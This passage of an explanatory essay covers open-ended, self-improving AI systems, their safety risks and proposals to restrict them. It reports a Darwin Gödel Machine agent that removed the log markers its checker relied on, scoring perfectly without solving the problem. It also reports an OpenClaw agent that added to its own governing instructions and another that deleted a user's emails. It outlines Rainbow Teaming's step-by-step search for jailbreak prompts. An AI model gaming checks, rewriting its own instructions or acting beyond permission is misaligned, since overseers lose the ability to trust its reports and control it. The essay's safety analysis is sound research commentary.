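In the third row, the original agent wrote every change, and the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on agents getting better at modifying themselves. But this version's progress levelled off early, so the advantage of self-modification might grow in a longer run.

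These comparisons are small. On Polyglot, 8 points is four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report only one score for each of the other versions. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. The results support open-ended search, but establishing how much it helps would require repeating the comparisons with equal budgets.

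#### Gaming the checks

The DGM's scores could have risen because its agents stored test answers. When o1 proposed an improvement, it could see the hidden tests for the task that the parent had failed, so it could have passed the answers to the next agent. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The improvement also held with other models and on other tasks, which suggests that the agents had not just stored answers.

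An agent did cheat in a separate experiment. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool that they never ran, for instance by writing a fake log showing that their code passed every test. Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to reduce such false claims and scored it with an automatic check, which relied on markers that the agent's code put into the log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. It had not solved the problem, but the check could no longer detect it. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's changes, which the archive had preserved.

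### Successors to the DGM

The DGM could change an agent's tools and instructions, but it could not retrain the language model or change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version might retrain the model, but they left this out because it takes so much computation. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In the DGM, it was a folder of Python code. A company supplied the language model that read and wrote this code, and the DGM's changes to the code did not improve that model.

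One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changed how the search chooses parents. It evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a low score may be worth keeping if its descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true value of every agent's clade could do everything a Gödel machine does. A real search has to estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far.

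*Hyperagents*, from March 2026, deals with a different limit. The DGM's method makes sense only for programming, where the tests measure the same skill that an agent needs to improve itself. Getting better at judging essays, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other writes the next hyperagent. The second part can also rewrite itself, so the system can change how it makes improvements. In principle this works for any task a computer can do. Like the DGM, the system keeps an archive and tests each new agent on a given task, so a person has to supply the task and a way to score it.

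### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has used a similar kind of search on problems in mathematics and computing. In FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result. The system stores good programs and includes some of them when it prompts the model for the next change. These systems improve programs that solve a given problem, but they do not rewrite themselves.

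Romera-Paredes and colleagues described FunSearch in *Nature*. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

People gave FunSearch the problem and an evaluator that counted the points and checked for lines. They also wrote most of the program, which added points to the set one by one. FunSearch evolved only the function that decided which points to try first. The result was short, readable code, so mathematicians could study how it built the set. The code is learnable as well as new by the standard of Hughes and colleagues.

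AlphaEvolve, introduced by Novikov and colleagues in 2025, can edit longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google also used it to improve how its data centres schedule jobs, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another program AlphaEvolve produced sped up a step in training Gemini and cut the total training time by about 1%. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successors, though engineers had chosen the step and defined what counted as faster.

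These results are stronger than the DGM's in one respect, because some were new to the world's experts, while the DGM mostly caught up with tools people had already built. But FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are weaker evidence for open-endedness because they optimize a fixed score and use variety to avoid getting stuck, whereas novelty search ignored the goal completely. Once the score stops rising, they have no mechanism for switching to a more interesting problem.

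A Chinese system called ASI-Evolve applies this kind of search to AI research. It proposes changes to a model's architecture, training data or learning algorithm, which are roughly the three things Clune wanted an AI-GA to learn. It then runs the experiments and uses the results to guide the next attempt. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, ASI-Evolve designed an attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) that gained 0.97 points on a standard test, where a human design had gained 0.34. The system starts with a store of human knowledge about the subject, and Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said people always provide an experiment's purpose and core ideas.

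### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has tried to automate the writing of a research paper from start to finish. Its system, The AI Scientist, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. *Nature* published the research behind the system in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*.

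The AI Scientist uses language models to review its drafts, because a program cannot measure a paper's value the way FunSearch's evaluator counts the points in a cap set. Sakana also sought human reviews by submitting three papers written by a later version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it.

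That paper tested a way of training neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the method did not help. A negative result is useful but modest, and workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference does. People had also picked the workshop, which set the general subject, and chosen which three papers to submit. The paper shows that a system can complete every step of a small project, but it is little evidence of whether the system could choose a series of projects that build on one another, as they do in open-ended science.

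In 2026, researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions tested agents on more demanding work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes how they took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each one to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on language models. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

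The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at deciding which hypothesis deserved more time and when to give up on an approach. Automated review tools caught many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to correct them. Neither agent used half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

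Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew which answers were their own. Even so, the failures matter for open-endedness, because an agent that cannot tell a promising direction from a dead end will not get far by choosing its own questions, however many experiments it can run. An archive might help by letting the agent return to earlier ideas, but the agent would still need a way to judge which ideas to keep, whereas the DGM and AlphaEvolve could use a test score.

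### Open-endedness in companies

Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into the approach. Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded, raised its $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, The Decoder reported. Another co-founder is Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on prioritised level replay. GV, one of the two investors that led the round, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four of the company's employees co-authored the DGM paper.

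According to GV, Recursive is building systems that identify their own limitations, write their own benchmarks and rewrite their own code. Recursive's first goal is a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs", which would start with AI research and then move on to other sciences.

A system that writes its own benchmarks would go further than the DGM, which tried to improve its scores on tests that people had written. But progress would be harder to measure. If the system's score doubled, it might have improved, or it might have written an easier benchmark. To find out which, outsiders would have to test it on tasks it had no part in choosing.

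Unlike Recursive at its launch, Sakana already has published results to build on. It opened a lab for recursive self-improvement in June 2026, and its announcement lists earlier projects that led to the lab. Several researchers behind the DGM worked at the company. In another project, LLM-Squared, a language model invented new methods for training language models on people's preferences. The best of these, DiscoPOP, shows AI improving a training algorithm and not just the code around a finished model.

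Sakana AI's roadmap starts with models built to act as agents, moves on to automated research, and ends with agents that write and test the code for their own architectures. The lab hopes this will let it compete without the computing budgets of the largest companies. David Ha, its chief executive, argues that intelligence comes from working under constraints. In a talk that Sakana AI (2026) published, he described a search he had run to design a walking robot's body and brain. With limits on size and energy, the search produced a small robot that walked like an insect, but without them it produced a giant robot with no brain that reached the goal by falling over.

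In October 2026, Sakana announced that it would also train its own language models from scratch, with the first small one due in spring 2027 if all goes well. This could remove one limit on its research. A company that experiments on another developer's model can usually change only the code around it, as the DGM did. With its own model, Sakana could let a search change how the model is trained and see whether the next model is better at searching. Each test would require training a model, which costs far more than running an agent on 200 programming tasks.

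### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

AI can also speed up AI research while people still decide what to work on. The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining its internal data, including results from unreleased models.

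METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace did double, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

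Most of the help came from models working as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control. Staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

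METR's estimate may exaggerate the improvement on some kinds of work, because the index it used consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models.

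In the DGM experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed the search method, so they could attribute a gain to the archive or to self-modification. METR could not separate causes as clearly in its assessment, but it measured progress in some of the strongest models in the world. The largest reported effect of AI on the development of such models has so far come mainly from AI assisting human researchers, and no open-ended system has shown a comparable effect.

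People still seem to supply the most important ideas. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

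## Why is open-ended learning hard to control?

Some people who build open-ended systems warn that they are hard to control, because the designer specifies only the conditions under which a system searches, not what it should produce. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's role to regulating an economy or allocating research funds. A regulator can encourage invention without knowing what people will invent, and some of the inventions may do harm.

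### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they may share. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might publish better ways to make biological weapons. Nobody knows what balance of freedom and control gives the most benefit for the least risk, either in a society or in open-ended software.

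Part of the difficulty is that a designer influences the result only indirectly. Ecoffet and his co-authors separate three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
- The explicit incentives are what the program actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

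In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives usually follow directly from the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentives are a guess about what will lead to creative results. Novelty search, for example, rewards a robot in a maze for ending up somewhere new, in the hope that it will eventually find the exit.

Evolution shows how much the three can differ. It favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and human intelligence was a by-product. Humans do not try to have as many descendants as possible, but want food and sex, which led to descendants in the past. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control separates sex from reproduction. Desires that once served the incentive can stop serving it when the environment changes.

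Ecoffet and colleagues do not think this is entirely bad. They think most of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped simply maximising reproduction. Much AI safety research aims to keep an AI's goals tied to what people specified, whereas the designer of an open-ended system might want its agents to outgrow their incentives. The human example offers limited reassurance, though, because we approve of how humans outgrew evolution using values that came from that change. A designer's values would not come from the agents' change, so the designer might dislike the outcome. An agent could also be extremely intelligent and still pursue something pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

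#### Five safety problems

The 2020 paper describes several ways in which an open-ended search can go wrong:

- **Specification:** the program rewards the wrong thing. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.
- **Robustness:** the agent meets something that its training did not prepare it for. The vacuum cleaner knocks over a vase because it has never learned that some objects are fragile.
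- **Assurance:** people cannot tell what an agent is doing or cannot safely switch it off. If a search invents a new kind of neural network, researchers may not be able to examine it with tools designed for familiar kinds.
- **Selective discovery:** the search has to find good candidates without ever trying a disastrous one. A program that looks for new ways to move a robot should not test one that wrecks the robot.
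- **The reality gap:** agents that work in a simulation fail in the real world. To test POET's walkers properly, someone would have to build a robot and a series of obstacle courses by hand.

Any AI system could have the vacuum cleaner's problems. Selective discovery is especially hard for an open-ended search because it is meant to try things nobody has tried before, and a program can't easily learn which of them are disastrous without trying some.

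Evidence from nature on whether people can steer such a process is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only about 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads devastated local wildlife and failed to control the pest. One difference is that breeders look at every generation and choose the parents, while the people who released the toads could not control what happened next. If that difference explains the results, control depends on being able to keep selecting rather than on getting the starting conditions right.

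Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using small, harmless systems to study how predictable open-ended search is. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it several times, continue each copy with different random numbers and see how much the results differ. If the copies produced similar agents, people could at least roughly predict where the search would lead. The paper makes few confident recommendations because hardly anyone had studied the problem.

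### Staying able to follow the system

Hughes and colleagues devote the last part of their 2024 position paper to safety. They focus on what people must be able to do for an open-ended system to remain useful to them, and call these abilities "minimum specifications" for any system worth building.

People need to understand, at least in part, the artifacts an open-ended system produces. Supervisors can't sensibly decide whether the system should continue in a direction if they can't tell why a new design matters. One remedy would be software that automatically explains the system's behavior, but the explanations would have to keep up with anything the system might invent. Another would be to design the system to teach its users as it goes.

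People also need to guide the search. They can guide an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its reward, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. Without guidance, a system working on mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems that nobody wants. Hughes and colleagues add that the system must follow directions and also point out unexpected results that may be important, because people cannot ask about something they have not imagined.

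Finally, markets and governments need time to adapt to a new technology, and feedback between automated systems can leave them very little. In a "flash crash", for example, automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes. The position paper therefore recommends that decision-makers be ready to change rules quickly, even after an artifact is in use. They would have to wait long enough to learn what the artifact does, but not so long that a harmful one becomes entrenched.

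#### Does a system stop being open-ended when people lose track?

Hughes and colleagues write that a system whose artifacts people can no longer follow may be unsafe and is no longer open-ended for those people. The second point follows from the learnability condition in their definition.

However, the definition only classifies the system and does not stop it from running. For example, a program might design new molecules that a laboratory then makes. If chemists learn from the first thousand designs but their predictions then stop improving, the program is no longer open-ended for them. It still sends designs to the laboratory, and the molecules may work or may be toxic. The danger is greater than before because nobody can judge the next design.

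The claim makes more sense as a reason for developers to care about safety. A developer who wants a system to produce knowledge for people must keep it understandable anyway, so usefulness and safety require some of the same work. This incentive is strong when the product is a scientific explanation but weaker when the product only has to function, since a company could sell a drug or a faster computer chip that nobody fully understands.

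Developers could also use the definition as an alarm by regularly asking people to predict what the system will produce next, and halting it when experience no longer improves their predictions. But the alarm would miss some dangers, because the definition lets the observer choose what to predict. People might get better at forecasting an agent's test scores without noticing how it achieves them.

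### Which risks have people observed?

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety must come before deploying open-ended AI agents. They identify seven kinds of risk. Few of these have been seen in a clearly open-ended system, and the paper acknowledges that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. The real-world incidents it cites involve what it calls precursors, mainly OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act in a user's own accounts.

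| Risk | Main support | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | The definition of novelty, and an agent that deleted a user's emails | Inferred, with an incident in a precursor |
| Loss of control in exchange for creativity | Guidance goes out of date as the system and its surroundings change | Inferred |
| Misalignment, meaning a departure from human values | An agent that added to its own instructions | Observed in a precursor |
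| Poor traceability | Small early changes can have large effects, so a result is hard to repeat or explain | Mostly inferred |
| Wasted resources | FunSearch needed about a million attempts to find a useful method for packing objects into bins | Observed as a cost, though the search succeeded |
| Harm to society | A comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and language models that learned to mislead their evaluators | Inferred for open-ended systems |
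| A trade-off between speed, novelty and safety | The rapid growth of OpenClaw | Inferred from one example |

The incidents vary in how relevant they are to open-endedness. In the email case, the user had told the agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. This failure is serious, but any agent that works for a long time with limited memory could fail in the same way, even if it never did anything new.

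The misalignment case is more relevant because the system altered something that was supposed to guide it. An OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and it took people two weeks to notice that its behaviour had changed. Sheth and colleagues rely on news reports and company posts for both incidents, so the details are less certain than those of a published experiment. A better-documented case is the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that defeated its own safeguards by removing the markers its checker relied on.

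#### Why a safety check can expire

The most distinctive argument in Sheth and colleagues is that a safety test of an open-ended system can go out of date. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact A causes and let M_t stand for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of the artifact is the harm the observer expects:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

An artifact passes the check if its risk is at most some limit ε. The check fails over time if an artifact passes but a later one from the same system exceeds the limit. For instance, an inspector might approve a system after seeing it design harmless enzymes, though it will eventually design a toxin.

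This shows that one test may not be enough, but it doesn't show that open-ended systems tend to become more dangerous. By definition, the artifacts they produce get harder to predict, and something can be unpredictable without being harmful. The person taking random steps along a line, for example, becomes harder to locate without becoming more dangerous. Experiments are needed to find out whether safety declines as a system learns.

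#### Safety before and after self-directed learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran such experiments on self-improving systems. One, Absolute-Zero, trains a single language model to invent coding tasks and then solve them. Shao's team compared models before and after this kind of training on standard tests of how they respond to harmful requests. Every model became less safe. When the team repeated the training and tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

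They saw similar losses in an agent that learns to use a computer by practising tasks based on its recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Safety could also decline when the model's weights stayed the same. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model from China, worked through a set of programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, so like Voyager it stored what it learned as text. Shao and colleagues then gave it these notes and asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the notes, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

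The experiments are good evidence that safety can decline during self-directed learning, but they do not isolate the cause. Training a model further on harmless tasks chosen by people can also weaken its refusals, and long notes about solving problems might make it more likely to comply no matter who wrote them. A comparison with human-chosen tasks and human-written notes would show how much of the decline comes from the system directing its own learning. The coding tasks probably rewarded working code and gave no credit for refusing, which would be a problem whoever chose them.

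#### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in an open-ended system must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. The registry where people share add-ons for it grew to over 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities.

The figures show that growth outpaced security in one case, but not that it had to, and the same thing happens with ordinary software. The trade-off seems real for a given set of checks, but a faster and more accurate way of checking artifacts could make a system both quicker and safer without reducing the variety of what it produces.

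The paper is also unclear about how much it would restrict. It says at one point that people must address the risks before "further development", but its title refers only to deployment. In reply to critics, Sheth and colleagues say they do not want to constrain development broadly. Their recommendations include mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems and tighter limits on exploration where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They would accept weaker guarantees in art and games.

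### Proposed remedies

One possible remedy is for people to approve what a system learns. Researchers have also proposed ways to guide or test a system without a person reviewing every step.

#### Human judgments as a guide

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which results people would prefer, then using that model to guide the search. A few human judgments could then influence many selections. Earlier researchers found that occasional human input made novelty search more efficient, but they did not test whether it made the results safer.

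OMNI already uses a language model in a similar way to choose interesting tasks, but an interesting task can be dangerous. A new way to make a virus more infectious would interest many biologists, so a guide that rewarded only interest might lead the search towards it. The guide would need to assess harm separately. It could also overrate some variations, and a search that tries thousands of them would probably find and exploit these errors.

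#### Safety that adapts

Hughes and colleagues expect some problems to be impossible to foresee, however carefully people design each part of a system. They therefore want safety measures that get stronger in response to failures. Sheth and colleagues similarly propose overseers that evolve alongside the system they watch. Simple monitors could check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones.

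This approach works when people notice a failure and can recover from it. Nobody noticed for two weeks that the OpenClaw agent's behaviour had changed, and in a more powerful system that might be too long. Adaptation doesn't help with failures that must not happen even once, which brings back the problem of selective discovery. An overseer that keeps changing also needs supervision.

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by keeping the system in a closed test environment or by capping how much more complex each artifact can be than the last. Such a cap would give people time to catch up. It might also block some stepping stones, though probably fewer than a rule requiring each step to look useful.

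#### Using open-ended search to find failures

A search that is good at finding surprises can look for weaknesses in other systems. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used one to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Their archive is a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack along the other, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The program repeats four steps:

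1. It picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the harm and style of that cell.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. A judge, also a language model, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 98% for two other small models, Mistral and Vicuna. A version of the search that wrote each prompt from scratch was less effective, so stepping stones helped here too. Many of the prompts also worked on models the search had not targeted.

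The same prompts can help repair a model. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. They then tested it on 300 prompts from the other three runs. Their success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%.

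The 39% is the better guide to how the model would cope with an attacker who adapts. The 0.3% measures resistance to prompts that the search had found against the old model, and those prompts closely resemble the ones in the training data. Samvelyan's team expects further rounds of attack and retraining to improve the result. One round already removed more than half of the successful attacks, which is a substantial benefit from an open-ended method.

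People chose the kinds of harm and the styles of attack, so the search could not reveal a type of danger that nobody had listed. It also tested models that stayed fixed during the search. Sheth and colleagues accept that such methods can make AI more robust, but they want testers to examine the whole open-ended process as it changes. Testers would then have to find weaknesses faster than the system developed new ones.

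### Why advocates continue

In the 2019 essay where he proposed AI-generating algorithms, Clune also discussed the risks he thought were specific to that approach. He left aside whether anyone should build general AI.

The largest risk was a sudden runaway process. An amount of computing power that had never produced much might be enough once researchers found the right combination of parts. A scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find it had created an intelligent being. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected plenty of warning signs, but he did not rule out a large jump that surprised everyone.

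Clune also worried about the values of the resulting AI. If researchers copied the brutal competition of natural evolution, they might produce an AI with a talent for violence and deception, because those traits help an agent win. They might do so by accident, or on purpose if they believed fierce competition was the fastest method. The AI would probably be harder to understand than one people had assembled piece by piece, although Clune conceded that large neural networks might become so opaque on either path that the difference would not matter.

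His last concern was that an AI-GA might cause suffering. Countless animals suffered during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and an AI-GA might repeat this with artificial agents if they can feel pain. He asked whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering, even if they would help produce general AI. He knew that many readers would dismiss the idea as science fiction, and wrote that raising it was risky for his career.

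Clune gave three reasons for publishing anyway. First, he argued that technology has generally done more good than harm, although he admitted that this one could be an exception. Second, he thought society could prepare better if it knew about the path and its dangers. Third, he found it hard to imagine that people would not pursue AI-GAs if they are the fastest route to general AI. He struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had failed to invent soon after it became possible. He said the decision had not been easy, and he had discussed it at length with people who thought he should not publish.

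These are reasonable grounds for publishing a warning, but Clune also used the essay to call for much more investment in the path he considered more dangerous. A warning gives people a chance to prepare, but bringing more researchers and money into the field leaves them less time to do it. Even if someone will eventually build an AI-GA, the date still matters because, by his own account, safety depends most on how well people understand an AI at about the time it becomes very powerful.

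His funding argument has a similar weakness, because it matches the share of resources to the chance of success without accounting for the harm success might cause. Clune acknowledged that the argument works only if the benefits outweigh the risks, and said he believed they did. But the record of past technologies only weakly supports that belief if this one may be an exception. His case for more money also rested on how few people were working on AI-GAs in 2019, but that reason is weaker now that investors are backing companies such as his.

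The best argument for continuing this research is that safety researchers need real systems to study. The 2020 paper, which Clune co-wrote, recommended learning to control small open-ended systems before anyone could build a dangerous one, and Clune called for safety research specific to AI-GAs in his 2019 essay. This argument supports experiments with mazes, obstacle courses and closed test environments. It gives less support to building the most capable system possible, because the lessons from small systems are most useful if researchers learn them before building more capable ones.

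Hughes and colleagues make a more ambitious case, arguing that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, just as societies have kept developing new norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable humans. They also think that the right safety measures may depend on how a system works, so researchers should develop the two together. Yet they say that nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that still has the problems they describe. A developer who accepted this would have to solve those problems first, which is a stricter order than the one in the title of Sheth and colleagues' paper.

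## What would the restriction proposals forbid?

Proposals to restrict AI set rules on four things: what an AI can do, how developers build it, how much computing power they use, and whether a person has approved the next step. The choice makes a large difference to open-ended research. Some proposals would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine because it rewrites its own code, but a limit on training would not apply to it because it never trains a model.

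### Bans on superintelligence

The simplest proposals ban a result. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a full draft treaty and describes how such a ban could work.

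The open letter does not limit methods or computing power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, defend this approach. They oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, which they argue would not directly address the risks and would still leave people able to build dangerous AI.

A ban on a result is hard to apply before the result exists. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the trained system could do, but that nobody can confidently predict this. Open-ended search makes prediction harder because its early artifacts may reveal little about later ones. Officials might therefore have to rely on developers' stated goals. A company that announced superintelligence as its goal would break the rule, but a laboratory running the same search to study evolution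 might not.

### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It sets four conditions for safety:

- No AIs improving other AIs.
- No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
- No unbounded AIs, meaning AIs whose developers cannot reliably say in advance what they will be able to do.
- A limit on general intelligence, so that no AI reaches a superhuman level across general tasks.

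National regulators would enforce the plan and could shut down training runs, withdraw licences or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.

#### "Found systems"

The ban on AIs improving AIs drew the most criticism. Under the plan, no AI could play "a major role" in research that improves AIs. A programmer could still let an AI assistant correct typos or write trivial functions. Critics replied that no clear line separates a minor role from a major one. Many programmers now edit functions that an AI has drafted. They could have written these functions themselves, only more slowly, so it is hard to say when the AI's help becomes major.

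ControlAI's team answered that the ban would cover only a very small share of AI activities, because it applied only to "found systems", which people find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, would be unaffected because a person writes each line of it.

One critic then pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system too. Its weights, like those of nearly every other useful AI today, come from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. The definition exempts ordinary software, as ControlAI's team said, but it exempts few AI systems.

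The critic is right but overstates the harm. The plan restricts what people may use a found system for, so ChatGPT could still answer questions about tax or chemistry. The plan would hinder AI research, and would do so more now than in 2024. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next for years. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this help has become important.

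The definition also does not clearly cover Darwin Gödel Machine agents. A language model wrote their code, so the code is neither human-written nor a set of weights produced by gradient descent. Lawyers could dispute whether selecting the best of many code changes counts as mathematical optimisation. But the rule seems intended to cover such agents, because one AI is improving another.

#### Unbounded AI and the limit on general intelligence

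The ban on unbounded AI would allow open-ended search in a narrow world, even though an open-ended system, under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, must keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict. Developers can know the limits of a system without knowing what it will do inside them. Nobody could predict which obstacle course POET would invent next, but it was clear that its agents could only move a pair of simulated legs. A system that can write and run any program has no such obvious limit, so the ban would become harder to comply with as researchers widen the search space, as they have been doing.

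The plan restricts general intelligence largely by requiring licences for models trained with more than certain amounts of computation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says he uses computation as the best available proxy because there is no accepted unit of intelligence. He also says that limits on computation cannot be the only safeguard, because better algorithms can improve a model without any extra computation. That is one reason the plan also bans particular kinds of system.

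### Limits on computing power

These limits are usually stated in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. In his example of how the United States could introduce the limits, companies would also have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants countries to stop short of general AI and superintelligence and build AI tools instead. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence.

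The same caps apply however a system learns, whether people train it on a fixed set of textbooks or it invents all its own tasks. This makes the rule easier to check than a ban on self-improvement, but it also means that the caps do not cover every project Aguirre fears. He told Fortune that fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", but a small program that improved itself without people could stay far below both caps.

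### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty uses all four kinds of rule. Article I bans developing superintelligence "by any means", and also bans attempts to develop it. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That is a much higher threshold than outperforming people at most jobs, but Article I also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.

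Article IV limits training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report the run beforehand, get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

For further training of an existing model, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. The limits are strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the 10²⁴ FLOP maximum for training a new model.

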